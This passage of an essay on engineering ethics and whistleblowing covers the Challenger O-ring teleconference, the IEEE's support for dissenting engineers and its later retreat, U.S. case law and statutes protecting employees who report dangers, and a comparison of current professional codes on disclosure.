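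Thiokol tested the rings in March. The experimenters squeezed a ring between two plates, then pulled the plates slightly apart to imitate how a joint opens at ignition. At 100°F the ring sprang back and stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. In a real booster the damage occurred within 0.6 seconds of ignition. Thiokol's engineering managers thought the results were too sensitive to release, and NASA did not see them until July.

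By then another inspection had shown that a primary seal in a nozzle joint had probably never sealed during the two minutes of a flight. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that the same failure in one of the joints between segments could bring "a catastrophe of the highest order--loss of human life". His boss endorsed the memo and stamped it "company private". Thiokol set up a team to fix the joints, but it could not get people or equipment. In October Boisjoly went to a conference to ask some 130 experts for help, but NASA had instructed him not to say how urgent the problem was.

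That month he complained in a report that senior managers apparently thought the booster contract was "ours for sure and the customer be damned". Thiokol had won the contract in competition, but if he was right, its managers then felt little competitive pressure to fix the booster. But he wrote this in exasperation over late purchase orders, so it is weak evidence of what the managers thought.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

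The forecast overnight low before Challenger's launch was 18°F. Boisjoly's *Telecon Meeting* describes how Thiokol's engineers spent the day persuading their managers to oppose a launch, then had less than an hour to prepare charts for an evening teleconference with NASA. The engineers expected the seals to be at 27 to 29°F in the morning and recommended waiting until the seals reached 53°F, the coldest temperature at which a booster had flown.

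NASA officials asked Boisjoly several times to quantify his concern. He said he could not, because he had shown them all the available data and had been trying to get more since October. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programmes, then declined to recommend a launch. George Hardy of NASA was "appalled" but would not launch over the contractor's objection. His colleague Lawrence Mulloy called the data inconclusive.

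Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, Thiokol's general manager, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers again, and Boisjoly put photographs of the blackened grease in front of them. Both gave up when nobody answered. Mason told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four senior executives voted without the engineers, and Kilminster rejoined the call and recommended launching. NASA accepted the recommendation without asking any questions. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven crew members.

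The managers did not have clear proof of danger. Four test motors with seals at 47 to 52°F had shown no leak, although workers had repaired the putty in their joints in a way that they did not repeat on flight boosters. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that NASA officials later told investigators the engineers' data "didn't hold together". Lund explained that he had always had to show NASA that the boosters were ready to fly. That evening he found himself trying to prove that they would fail, and could not. This shift in the burden of proof best explains why he changed his mind. It was also the error, because data too thin to settle whether seven people will die are a reason to wait.

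### What the tests required that night

De George's test requires little of Boisjoly. The harm was serious and he had told his superiors, but he had not gone to Thiokol's board of directors, so in the months after the July memo he was arguably not yet permitted to go public, let alone obliged. On the night before the launch there was no time to reach the board, so the test makes sense only if "available" channels means those available before morning. Even on that reading, he could not quantify the danger, and impartial observers might have sided with Mulloy.

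De George's requirement of likely success produces the strangest result, because it would have excused Boisjoly from making a telephone call that might have saved the crew. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch knew nothing of Thiokol's initial recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition. It concluded that they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. The head of NASA's propulsion centre said that his "reporting chain" did not require him to tell them. Boisjoly had no evidence that a call to the right person would work, because he didn't know how little those officials had heard.

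Davis's account could be more demanding. The boosters contained Boisjoly's work, and his silence let that work contribute to whatever Thiokol was doing. If it was serious wrongdoing to expose the crew, without their knowledge, to a risk the engineers had rejected, then Boisjoly had a duty to warn someone outside the conference, even if the warning was unlikely to succeed. But if Lund and the others had honestly misjudged the seals, it is less clear that there was any wrongdoing for him to be part of. The objection about honest mistakes therefore matters in the case Davis chose, though he applied his theory to what Boisjoly did after the accident.

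Boisjoly thought that the engineers had done their duty by speaking up within the chain of command. In *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, he quotes a rule of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics that members must tell an employer the consequences of overruling them. He had done that. The rule is close to canon 12 of 1947, and neither requires more. But he also quotes a 1967 article published by the IEEE, which he presents as timeless, urging engineers whose warnings fail to use "whatever avenues we can find". Nobody at Thiokol did so that night. A NASA engineer who shared their worries said afterwards that "you don't override your chain of command".

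On the coordination argument, the responsibility falls mainly on Lund. Kilminster would sign only if Lund approved, and NASA would not fly over Thiokol's objection. Lund's engineers had already refused, and his own refusal would have stopped the launch. Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that he could not defend making himself an exception to the agreement among engineers, because his reasons were his company's welfare and his own, and accepting such reasons from other engineers would make the agreement worthless. They suggest that Lund should have told Mason not to hire an engineer if Mason wanted someone who thought like a manager.

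Lund might also have realized that he could insist that someone brief the astronauts and let them decide. They knew about the ice on the boosters but not about the O-rings, so on Luegenbiehl and Davis's reading they were members of "the public" with respect to the seals. But the codes of the time did not make clear that an astronaut was a member of the public, and NSPE's reference to "accepted standards" of safety did not help with a joint so new that no standards existed.

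Luegenbiehl and Davis treat the engineers' recommendation as evidence that engineers put safety first in practice, but it is mixed evidence at best. By Boisjoly's account, only he and Thompson kept arguing, two others spoke a few sentences, and the rest said nothing. Mason later told the commission that the engineers had not been unanimous. If the shuttle had landed safely, few people outside the room would have learned that Lund had switched from judging as an engineer to judging as a manager. Kilminster's signed statement presented its reasons as an "engineering assessment", although Boisjoly says that the engineers made none during the break.

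Lichtenberg's point about descriptions fits Mason's remark well. Mason was inviting Lund to see a question about the safety of a seal as a business decision. A code could have given the people in the room a way to describe it as a safety question, but only if one of them had thought to use it.

### The testimony and what it cost

President Reagan appointed the commission, chaired by William Rogers, to investigate the accident. Before the first closed hearing, on 14 February 1986, Thiokol's lawyers told the witnesses to answer yes or no and volunteer nothing. Boisjoly writes in *Post-Disaster Treatment* that he, Thompson and Allan McDonald, who had run Thiokol's booster project, ignored this advice. Some days later Boisjoly answered a commissioner's question by handing over a packet of his memos and reports, which upset the company's attorney. On 25 February he publicly contradicted Mason's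 account of the teleconference.

This was external whistleblowing, since he gave outsiders papers that his employer wanted to keep private. It fits De George's conditions awkwardly, because disclosure could no longer save the crew. Davis's account fits better. Boisjoly had spent hours explaining the joints to managers at Thiokol and NASA for what he took to be an honest inquiry. He came to believe that they were using his explanations to sound well informed while they told half-truths, and that his own work was therefore helping to mislead the commission. He could end his part in that only by correcting the record.

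But Boisjoly also gives a reason that favours De George. He thought it "unconscionable" for managers to withhold the truth that the shuttle programme needed to make proper corrections. More crews were going to fly on redesigned boosters, so there was still serious harm to prevent. This supports Kline's complaint that Davis misread the case. The documentary evidence was strong by then, and a presidential commission was already listening, so even the requirement of likely success could be met.

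The disclosure did help. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that NASA and Thiokol had failed to recognise the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flight. Boisjoly's memos documented much of that sequence from inside Thiokol.

From mid-March Thiokol kept him away from NASA and the main work on redesigning the joint, while telling him how important he was to that work. On 1 May the president of its aerospace operations rebuked him for airing the company's dirty laundry. The next day he and McDonald told the commission about their changed jobs. Rogers said they had been "punished for being right". Thiokol called the changes a reorganisation. *Punishing the Whistle-Blowers*, a Los Angeles Times editorial from that month, found this explanation hard to believe. The company later told Congress it was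 proud of the employees who had testified.

After some angry senators intervened, Thiokol gave McDonald his old job back and restored Boisjoly's contact with NASA, though Boisjoly thought this superficial. Some colleagues blamed the two men for damaging the company, whereas Davis's agreement among engineers would lead one to expect the opposite. By Boisjoly's account, some of those who had kept quiet received promotions. In July 1986 he told Thiokol he would not return to work. He took extended sick leave and then, from January 1987, received disability pay at 60 percent of his former salary, which was due to stop after two years.

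## What protection engineers got for following the code

Boisjoly never went back to work at Thiokol, even though a presidential commission and some angry senators supported him. An engineer who warns about a less famous machine must seek help from her professional society, a court, a licensing board or a whistleblower statute.

### Discipline or defence

The IEEE adopted its code in 1974 without a procedure for applying it. By 1977 its leaders disagreed about what such a procedure should do. According to a timeline that ethics campaigners published in IEEE Spectrum, members of the board of directors wanted only to discipline engineers who broke the code. The United States Activities Board, which handled professional matters for American members, also wanted to support engineers who risked their jobs by following it. Under the directors' plan, the IEEE could have expelled an engineer for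 hiding a danger but would have offered no support to one who lost her job for reporting it.

The activities board drafted procedures for both discipline and support. In *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice*, Elden (2015) recalls that Unger led the work on discipline and that he himself led the work on support. The directors accepted both procedures in 1978 and created a Member Conduct Committee to administer them.

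IEEE's promise of support was weak. Its policy was that members in jeopardy for following the code "may be offered assistance" if the board or its representative thought it warranted. The executive committee could also file a friend-of-the-court brief, as the institute had done for the BART engineers.

The IEEE bylaws (2022) require a hearing and then a two-thirds vote of the directors present to censure, suspend or expel a member. Unger reported that the committee used its disciplinary power once in its first 18 years. Its support function was almost unused in the same period, he said, because hardly any members knew it existed.

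### Virginia Edgerton and the police computer

The committee's first support case began before the committee existed. Virginia Edgerton was a senior information scientist working for New York City on PROMIS, a system that prosecutors would use to track cases awaiting trial. She had assumed that PROMIS would run on a backup computer, but it was to share the main computer with SPRINT, which police dispatchers used to find the patrol car nearest to an emergency call. SPRINT usually answered within seconds. Edgerton thought the extra work might slow it down, and she wanted someone to study this before the city went ahead.

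Konstantis and Tsakalakis use IEEE documents of the time to reconstruct what happened next. The project director, Sarwar Kashmeri, refused to look into the problem. On 25 May 1977 Edgerton telephoned the IEEE, which referred her to Unger. He sent her to a systems manager at Columbia University's computer centre, who found the matter complex and her concerns reasonable. On the advice of Unger's working group, she set out her concerns in a memo to Kashmeri, who rejected it. With the group's encouragement, she then gave the memo to her employers, the city's Criminal Justice Coordinating Council, and Kashmeri fired her.

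This was internal whistleblowing, much like the BART engineers' approach to a director. Kashmeri answered the IEEE's questions only after Manhattan's district attorney, who chaired the project, asked him to. He said that Edgerton had broken a policy requiring his approval before she sent the memo to the council. An organisation has some reason to want complaints to go through a manager first, but Edgerton's had. Such a policy could also let a manager stop any complaint about his own decision.

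The Member Conduct Committee later recommended that the IEEE support her, and the board agreed. By then she had lost her job, and she never got it back. The city did not acknowledge any problem, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Passionate Proponent of Professional Ethics for Engineers*. In 1979 the IEEE's committee on social implications gave her its public-interest award. The IEEE's president, Jerome Suran, said at the ceremony that the award was for her courage and that her technical judgement might be wrong. Later that year Unger told a trade magazine of informal signs that the city would buy another computer for SPRINT, so her warning may have worked even though the IEEE could not protect her.

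The case was also a warning to the institute, because its own volunteers had encouraged the step that led to Edgerton losing her job. She was grateful for their help, but another member might have blamed them.

### The hotline and Salvador Castro

In 1983 Unger wrote guidelines for engineers who disagree with their managers on ethical grounds. He advised an engineer to get the technical facts straight, raise the problem early and at the lowest level that can deal with it, keep her tone impersonal, and save her records. He also discussed when to resign, complain anonymously or go outside the organisation. An engineer who followed the guidelines would have a better chance of winning the argument and, if she lost it, better evidence for a lawsuit, but they could not support her financially.

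In the mid-1990s the IEEE went further. It set up an ethics committee, sent the code to members every year, and opened an ethics hotline in August 1996. Volunteers answered most of the serious inquiries, usually by e-mail. They did not give legal advice, tell callers what to do or speak for the institute.

One caller said his managers had told him to falsify tests on computer chips in order to cheat the supplier. Another said a university official had fired him for insisting on emergency exit lights that the law required. The volunteers sometimes told engineers with a good grievance but a weak case to drop it and look for other work. Unger (1999), in *IEEE Engineering Ethics Cases*, concedes that the committee had not carefully investigated most of these stories and did not know how most of them ended.

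The hotline received between 50 and 100 calls in its year of operation, from a society with more than 330,000 members. The accountants' institute, which Unger describes as about the same size, received more than 7,000 calls a year on its ethics line. Accountants may have more routine questions, but Unger also thought few IEEE members had heard of the hotline.

Two callers later won the Member Conduct Committee's support, the first since Edgerton. One was almost certainly Salvador Castro, who had found a defect in a breathing device for infants. IEEE Spectrum calls the device an incubator and Unger's anonymized account calls it a respirator, but they appear to describe the same case. A misplaced relief valve could expose infants' lungs to dangerously high pressure. The company would not fix it and fired Castro, who reported the design to the Food and Drug Administration. A medical engineer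 from the hotline met him and judged his request sound, and the board voted to support him and to enter his case once it reached the courts.

IEEE Spectrum dates the case to 1988, which is hard to reconcile with the hotline opening in 1996. The support achieved little. In a list compiled in 2003 or later, the IEEE still named the BART brief as the only one it had ever filed, and in 2021 IEEE Spectrum reported that Castro's case was still in court in Pennsylvania.

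### Why the board stopped helping

In July 1997 the IEEE's insurance committee recommended closing the hotline as too risky. The executive committee ordered it closed in August, without hearing from the ethics committee, and then appointed a task force to review the ethics committee's work. In February 1998 the task force reported that the ethics committee was doing an excellent job and recommended reopening the hotline immediately. The executive committee rejected the recommendation and refused to release the report, even to Unger, who chaired the ethics committee.

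The campaigners writing in IEEE Spectrum say the board never published its reasons. Most of the surviving arguments come from Unger, who lost the dispute, and Elden, who was on the Member Conduct Committee at the time.

The main concern about the hotline was liability. An engineer who took bad advice might sue the IEEE, and so might an employer who thought volunteers had turned an employee against the company. Unger replied that there had been no hint of a lawsuit over the hotline, and that the accountants' institute and the American Association of University Professors had never faced one over similar services. Insurers had also offered the task force a million dollars of cover for about $5,000 a year, less than two cents a member. The treasurer called the policies unsatisfactory but did not explain why.

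Unger had the stronger argument, though the risk was real. To show that the IEEE already tolerated larger risks, he pointed out that it ran its own standards operation without liability insurance, and that the mechanical engineers' society had paid $4.74 million in damages and costs over its standards work. But in that case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held a society responsible for what volunteers did with its apparent authority. A cautious lawyer could reasonably have worried about volunteers on a hotline, whatever disclaimers they gave.

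The executive committee's lawyers also raised the institute's tax status. The ethics committee had proposed a support fund, paid for by voluntary contributions, to help engineers in important cases. A tax-exempt charity may not channel its money to insiders, and the IEEE's attorney thought there was a small chance that the tax authorities would see the fund that way. He suggested asking them for a ruling, which would cost $5,000 to $10,000. The ethics committee agreed, but then met the objection that the request might prompt an investigation of the IEEE's other activities. The professors' association, a charity of the same kind, had run such a fund for over 40 years without trouble. The tax concern seems little more than an excuse, although an institute with something to fear from an audit would have had a reason to raise it.

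Such a fund need not have been large. The $75,000 that the BART engineers reportedly accepted in 1975 was worth roughly $230,000 in 1999, or about 70 cents for each IEEE member. Pooling the risk would have left the few engineers who face disclosure with much less to lose, but it would also have attracted some weak claims that the committee would have had to turn away.

The most principled objection was that the IEEE should stay out of ethical disputes between engineers and employers. Wally Read, a former IEEE president, made this argument in 1998 to the Member Conduct Committee, which he had joined. ETHW's *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*, Elden's memoir, describes him as a top industry executive. Elden believes that members with business interests led the retreat. But an honest director could have shared Read's view, because the IEEE's members include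 managers as well as the engineers who work for them, and a society that hears mainly from the dismissed employee can easily get the facts wrong.

Neutrality is still an odd position for a society with a public-safety clause in its code. The code requires an engineer to side with the public when a manager wants to hide a danger. If the society then refuses to look at the dispute, she alone bears the consequences of obeying it.

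According to IEEE Spectrum, the board also removed the support campaigners Unger, Elden and two colleagues from the ethics and conduct committees. Elden's five-year term ended after three years, and the campaigners suspect his advocacy was the reason. The timing is less clear for Unger, because the board had re-elected him as chair shortly before the February 1998 meeting.

### The rule of 2005 and the campaign against it

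The IEEE merged the two committees, and Elden says that from about 1999 the new committee made a practice of staying out of disputes between employees and employers. One former chair told him that no such dispute had reached the committee in six years. In 2005 the board wrote the practice into the committee's operations manual, which said it "shall not be involved in employee-employer disputes". A separate bylaw forbade the committee to advise individuals.

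The sentence follows one on collective bargaining. The constitution of the IEEE (2010) forbids bargaining on pay and working conditions, so the sentence might have been meant only to keep the institute from acting as a trade union. But when Elden asked, a senior staff manager told him that it also covered professional and ethical disputes. The IEEE's policy on ethical support already dealt with the union problem less drastically, by having the committee send the employer a letter disclaiming any intention to bargain.

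Elden argued that the 2005 rule was void because an operations manual cannot overrule a bylaw. The bylaws allow the IEEE to support engineers, and they direct requests against employers to this committee. His argument seems right, but the wording is only that the IEEE "may offer support", so the board could turn down every request without breaking the bylaws. The argument also doesn't apply to the ban on advice, which was in a bylaw.

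In 2017 the IEEE's president, Karen Bartleson, referred Elden's challenge to a committee on ethics programs. In *Recommendations to the IEEE Ad Hoc Committee on Ethics Programs*, Elden, Larsen and colleagues (2017) asked the committee to delete both restrictions, reopen the hotline and publish yearly figures on cases. They also wanted a constitutional amendment so that no later board could undo the reform without a members' vote. The committee had itself proposed advice and support for members facing ethical problems, and for a while the campaign looked likely to succeed.

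The board reworded the code in November 2017 but left the support function as it was. Two years later, The Institute (2019), the IEEE's member publication, reported that another committee would consider an ombudsperson and a whistleblower program for members. The Institute (2021) announced more modest changes: a single reporting line, a separate panel to review complaints, and five years instead of two to report a violation.

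The new line handles complaints about people taking part in the IEEE's own activities. IEEE's *Ethics Reporting Line FAQ* (2021) did not mention members' employers. In a later version, online in December 2025, the IEEE states that it "will not review or accept reports regarding any other organization" and advises members who want help with an employer to find their own counsel or consult the employer. The IEEE forbids retaliation against anyone who uses the line in good faith, which protects people who report misconduct at an IEEE conference but not an engineer who reports a dangerous respirator at work. The IEEE keeps the line's cases confidential, so Unger's count of one disciplinary case in 18 years remains the best figure on enforcement.

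The bylaw on support was still in force in 2022, but there is no sign that the IEEE had resumed using it by December 2025. Elden, who was 89 in 2021, has kept up the argument. *IEEE's Engineers and Technologists Need Their Own Professional Society*, his tribute to Unger, who died in July 2023, proposes such a society as the remedy.

### The public-policy exception

An engineer without her society's help can still sue. The main obstacle is at-will employment, and the main exception is the public-policy rule, created by courts, which bars employers from firing even at-will employees for reasons that violate clear public policy. An early example is *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters* (1959), in which a California appeals court let a man sue the union he said had fired him for refusing to lie under oath. The court easily identified a public policy because perjury is a crime,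 but an engineer who relies on a code of ethics has a harder case because no legislature enacted the code.

Castro sued in Pennsylvania, where precedent made it hard for fired employees to win such cases. In *Geary v. United States Steel* (1974), the state's highest court rejected the claim of a salesman who had gone over his superiors' heads because he thought a new steel pipe was dangerous. By his account the company then withdrew the pipe, but he lost his job. The court noted that judging product safety was not part of his job, though an engineer could at least argue that it was part of hers.

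The leading case on professional codes is *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980). Grace Pierce, a doctor, was in charge of testing a liquid medicine for diarrhoea, intended partly for infants. It contained 44 times the concentration of saccharin allowed in diet soft drinks, and some scientists suspected saccharin of causing cancer. Her colleagues on the project at first shared her doubts but gave way to management. Pierce refused to continue, citing the Hippocratic oath. Ortho took her off the project, and she resigned and sued.

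New Jersey's Supreme Court recognised the public-policy exception and said that a professional code may sometimes express public policy. It added that professionals have a special duty to follow their codes, which may require them to refuse an employer's orders. But a code that serves only the profession's interests would probably not count as public policy, and neither would an employee's personal morals.

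Pierce still lost. The court pointed out that Ortho could not test the drug on people without the Food and Drug Administration's approval, so nobody was in immediate danger. It treated the case as a disagreement among doctors about saccharin, and feared that research would become impossible if any doctor could stop a project by citing the oath. One justice dissented. Engineers often quote the ruling for what it says about codes, but its reasoning would also have counted against Edgerton, who wanted a study because she did not know whether the danger was real.

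Later New Jersey cases show when a code protects an employee who follows it. In 1982 an appeals court allowed the claim of a pharmacist who had refused to close his counter while the rest of the store stayed open. The court ruled for him because his code and the state's regulations both protected customers. In 1985 it rejected the claim of a nurse who had refused on moral grounds to give dialysis to a dying patient. Her code let nurses decline such work, but the court thought this provision served the nurse's conscience more than the public. Unger's rejected provision, which would have left each engineer to judge what benefits humanity, would probably have failed to protect engineers for the same reason.

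Michigan took a much narrower view in *Suchodolski v. Michigan Consolidated Gas* (1982). An internal auditor said the company had fired him for reporting bad management, and he relied on the code of the Institute of Internal Auditors. The state's Supreme Court held that a private association's code does not establish public policy. Employees could sue if, for instance, the employer had punished them for refusing to break the law or for exercising a statutory right. The court regarded the auditor's complaint as a dispute about how to run a company.

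Michigan's rule has a good democratic argument in its favor, which resembles Friedman's. If a professional society's code could create public policy, a few thousand members could in effect legislate for every employer in the state. The bidding ban that NSPE once kept in its code shows why a court might not want to trust those members. But courts do not have to accept every rule in a code, and New Jersey's test would have excluded the ban because it served the profession.

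Colorado's Supreme Court went furthest in the engineer's favour, in *Rocky Mountain Hospital v. Mariani* (1996). A health insurer dismissed Diana Mariani, a certified public accountant, after she objected to accounts she thought were misleading. She relied on a rule against knowingly misrepresenting facts. The court held that a professional code can be a source of public policy if it serves the public, gives a clear instruction and covers more than technical matters. Judges must also weigh the public interest against the employer's need to make legitimate business decisions. The ruling allowed Mariani to take her case to trial, where she would still have to prove it.

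The rule in *Mariani* came from the state accountancy board, which the legislature had created, so the case does not settle whether a private society's code would be enough. A licensed engineer can point to a state rule that requires her to report a danger, but most engineers in industry are unlicensed and usually have only the code of a society such as the IEEE. That code would not support a claim in Michigan. It might in Colorado or New Jersey if a judge found its wording specific enough, though the phrase in the 1974 code, "speak out against abuses", is not very specific.

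The contract argument in the IEEE's 1975 brief later succeeded in a case brought by a lawyer. In *Wieder v. Skala* (1992), New York's highest court allowed a claim by an associate who said his firm had dismissed him for insisting that it report a colleague's misconduct, as the bar's rules required. The court held that his employment included an implied promise that the firm would not stop him from following those rules. It stressed that he could have lost his licence for keeping quiet. In 2003 it refused to extend this reasoning to a doctor employed by a newspaper. An engineer without a licence would be in a position even less like Wieder's.

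### What licensing boards can do

Depending on the state, a licensing board can reprimand or fine an engineer, put her on probation, or suspend or revoke her licence. After two walkways fell in a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri's board revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the structural design, citing gross negligence in checking a connection. A state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. This kind of negligence leaves evidence in drawings and wreckage, but a board may never learn that an engineer kept quiet about a danger.

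In principle, a licensing board could discipline a licensed manager who ordered an engineer to hide a fault. But it cannot make a company rehire the engineer or pay her lost wages, and it has little power over an unlicensed manager.

Boards can also discourage criticism. Mats Järlström, an Oregon man with an engineering degree but no state licence, worked out that the formula for timing yellow traffic lights did not allow enough time for cars turning a corner. He described himself as an engineer when he wrote to the state's engineering board about the problem, and in 2017 the board fined him $500 for practising without a licence. He sued, the state conceded that it had violated his right to free speech, and a federal court ruled in his favour.

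NSPE's Board of Ethical Review has none of these powers. It works from submitted facts, without witnesses or a hearing, and says that its opinions are for education and do not judge particular people. That is why it could tell engineers in 1965 to refuse dangerous work even if they lost their jobs, though it had no way to help anyone who lost a job by refusing. Courts and licensing boards may find its reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

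### How statutes came to protect reports

Legislators have mostly avoided the question of codes by specifying which reports are protected. Congress did this one industry at a time, often after a scandal or an accident. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covers complaints about dangers at work. Later statutes cover nuclear power, aviation, company accounts, consumer products and cars. The Labor Department now handles retaliation complaints under more than twenty such statutes. State laws are often broader. Michigan, for example, passed a general whistleblower act in 1980 that protects employees who report a violation of law to a public body.

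The advantage of this approach over a code is that an employer can find out in advance what the law protects, and a judge can compare a report with a regulation without having to decide what a good engineer would do. The employee usually needs only a reasonable belief that someone has broken the law. But new dangers may be legal, and engineers often see them before legislators do.

Some statutes therefore protect reports of danger as well. Since 2007 a federal law has covered employees of public transit agencies and their contractors who report hazardous safety conditions, so engineers in the position of Hjortsvang and his colleagues would now have a claim. Another law covers employees of NASA's contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It protects only reports to certain recipients, such as a member of Congress, an inspector general or a manager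 responsible for investigating misconduct, and does not cover a call to a newspaper. Boisjoly's memos would probably qualify today.

An engineer who follows her code and the philosophers' advice can still go unprotected because of the details of the law. De George wanted her to try every internal channel first. Michigan's act does not protect a complaint that stays inside the company, while New Jersey's generally requires written notice to a supervisor before she goes to a public body. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects only whistleblowers who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Deadlines are also short, with 30 days to complain under the 1970 safety act and 180 under the consumer product law. The IEEE's support procedure gave its committee 120 days to investigate, so a member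 who waited for the result could have lost her rights under the safety act.

Whether the law protects an engineer who reports the sticking boiler valve depends on whether the boiler is a consumer product. If it is for homes, federal law requires the maker to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. An engineer who complains that her company has failed to do so is reporting a violation, and the statute protects her. If the company sells the boiler only to factories, that law does not apply, and she is protected only if another federal or state rule covers her.

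New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986 comes closest to protecting employees who follow a code of ethics. It covers employees who object to something they reasonably believe is incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety or the environment. Mobil dismissed Myron Mehlman, a toxicologist, after he warned that its Japanese subsidiary was selling petrol with too much benzene. He won nearly $7 million under the act, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the award in 1998. The act also protects licensed health workers who object to patient care that violates "any professional code of ethics", but the legislature did not extend that provision to engineers.

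## What the codes say now about disclosure

Diana Mariani got her case to trial because she could point to a professional rule with a clear instruction. An engineer or programmer dismissed in 2026 would probably cite one of four codes, some of which give clearer instructions on disclosure than others.

The IEEE board last revised its code in June 2020, and NSPE last revised its own in July 2019. The Association for Computing Machinery's code (ACM, 2018) is for all computing professionals, including students. IEEE and ACM also share a 1999 code for software engineers, the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*.

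| | IEEE, 2020 | ACM, 2018 | IEEE Computer Society, 1999 | NSPE, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers must disclose | Factors that might endanger the public or the environment | Any signs of system risks that might result in harm | Any actual or potential danger they reasonably believe comes from software | Overruled judgements that endanger life or property; a client's insistence on substandard plans; alleged breaches of the code |
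| To whom | Not stated | Leaders, then unspecified | "Appropriate persons or authorities" | Employer or client, and any other appropriate authority |
| Going outside the employer | Unmentioned | Permitted: it "may be necessary" | Required if the appropriate authority is outside | Required if another authority is appropriate, and always for substandard plans |
| Confidentiality | No rule on employers' information | Yields to evidence of a breach of law, company rules or the code, but only towards appropriate authorities | Applies where consistent with the public interest and the law | One rule with an exception for law and the code, another with none |
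| Retaliation | Forbidden against people who report a violation | Not in the code; the enforcement procedure forbids it | Managers may not punish anyone for ethical concerns | No specific rule |
| Sanction | Censure, suspension or expulsion, under the bylaws | From a letter of admonishment to expulsion | None named | None named |

NSPE's code is the most definite about notifying outside authorities, but it covers fewer situations than it once did. The 1964 code required engineers to report dangerous conditions they observed, whereas the main duty to notify now applies only when someone overrules an engineer's judgement. An engineer who comes across a danger in another team's product has no express duty to report it unless she thinks someone has broken the code.

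NSPE's two confidentiality rules conflict. The first lets engineers reveal information when the law or the code authorises or requires it, but the second forbids them to disclose an employer's technical processes without consent and makes no exception. NSPE's board put public safety first in 1961, but an employer's lawyer can still cite the second rule.

The software engineering code comes closest to setting out a procedure for disclosure. It tells engineers to report "significant issues of social concern" to the employer or client, and dangers to whoever can deal with them. They should raise serious violations of the code with the people involved, or with the authorities when that would be impossible, counter-productive or dangerous. Managers may not ask an engineer to break the code. These rules would have applied well to Virginia Edgerton, who was dismissed for raising a concern about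 a police computer. But the phrase "as appropriate" qualifies nearly every clause, and the code states no penalty for engineers who ignore it.

Both computing codes draw partly on the idea of a contract between professionals. Each list of drafters includes a Michael Davis, almost certainly the philosopher, and ACM's president introduced the 2018 code as "a contract among ourselves as professionals". The software engineering code requires engineers to make sure employers know of their commitment to it. On Davis's account, this knowledge should discourage managers from asking engineers to break the code.

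### Who hears a complaint

ACM has a detailed procedure for breaches of its code. Under the version in force in August 2022, a complaint normally had to arrive within 180 days. The chair of the ethics committee could then recommend a remedy, such as a ban on attending conferences or publishing in ACM's journals. A member who disagreed could have a hearing before ACM's council or, sometimes, a panel of three. The council could impose a sanction only if three-quarters of all its members voted for it. But ACM could decline any complaint, and one example it gave was a dispute in which another organisation has "a more substantial interest", as an employer would in a quarrel with one of its engineers.

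The IEEE's refusal is firmer, because its *Ethics Reporting Line* is closed to all complaints about members' employers. The code's clause on retaliation applies to every member, so a manager who belongs to the IEEE and fires an engineer for reporting a breach of the code has plainly broken that clause. But the engineer has nowhere within the IEEE to take the matter. The clause also may not cover an engineer who reports a danger that nobody caused by breaking the code.

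### How the IEEE's wording changed

The IEEE's 1974 code called on engineers to "speak out against abuses", and a later version kept the phrase. *Codes of Ethics*, an appendix to a computing textbook from the late 1990s, reprints that later version, although the IEEE had replaced it by then. The reprinted version made both confidentiality and loyalty conditional on the rest of the code. It also required members to help employers anticipate the consequences of their projects, "direct or indirect, immediate or remote".

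In August 1990 the IEEE board cut the code to ten short items. The *Code of Ethics* (1990) committed members "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". "Factors" covers honest mistakes, which the earlier word "abuses" did not clearly cover, and "might" helped engineers like Edgerton, who could not yet be sure of the danger.

Other changes in the 1990 code were less helpful. It replaced the duty to "speak out" with a duty to "disclose". Speaking out means saying something in public, or at least loudly, but a member who quietly tells her supervisor about a danger has arguably disclosed it, and the AIEE's code of 1912 already required that much. The board also removed the rules on loyalty and confidentiality, so an engineer who goes to a regulator breaks no IEEE rule about secrets, but her employment contract probably contains one. Under the older code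 she could have replied that her profession puts public safety ahead of an employer's secrets, whereas the 1990 code gave her only a general duty to disclose.

The 1990 text also made members responsible for "engineering decisions" consistent with public safety. By the November 2013 revision, this had become "decisions" (IEEE, 2013). The difference would matter to someone in Robert Lund's position at Thiokol. He was told to put on his management hat, and might have argued that approving the launch was no longer an engineering decision.

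The code's reference to AI dates from November 2017, before the better-known revision of 2020. In 2017 the board voted unanimously to require members to hold public safety paramount, 43 years after the Engineers' Council for Professional Development had done so. It added commitments to "ethical design" and sustainable development. It also expanded an older duty to improve the understanding of technology, which now covers the "societal implications" of new technologies, "including intelligent systems". Two reasons for these changes were growing concern about AI and long pressure from members interested in the social effects of engineering, the group that had started the campaign for the 1974 code.

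The 2020 revision kept the wording on intelligent systems and arranged the code under three headings. Its main additions were the protection of other people's privacy, a ban on harassment and the clause on retaliation. The Institute (2021) explained that nobody had re-examined the policies for many years, and linked the changes to fair treatment of contributors to the profession. Privacy is relevant to AI because companies train and run many systems on personal data, but AI was not the only reason for adding it. The retaliation clause was new to the code of ethics, though IEEE (2014) had already put a similar rule in a separate code of conduct.

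Neither revision created a specific duty to disclose the dangers of an AI system. A member could improve public understanding of intelligent systems by giving talks for years without mentioning a fault in her own company's model. To reveal the fault, she would have to rely on the clause about dangers, which has been in the code since 1990.

### AI guidance in 2025 and 2026

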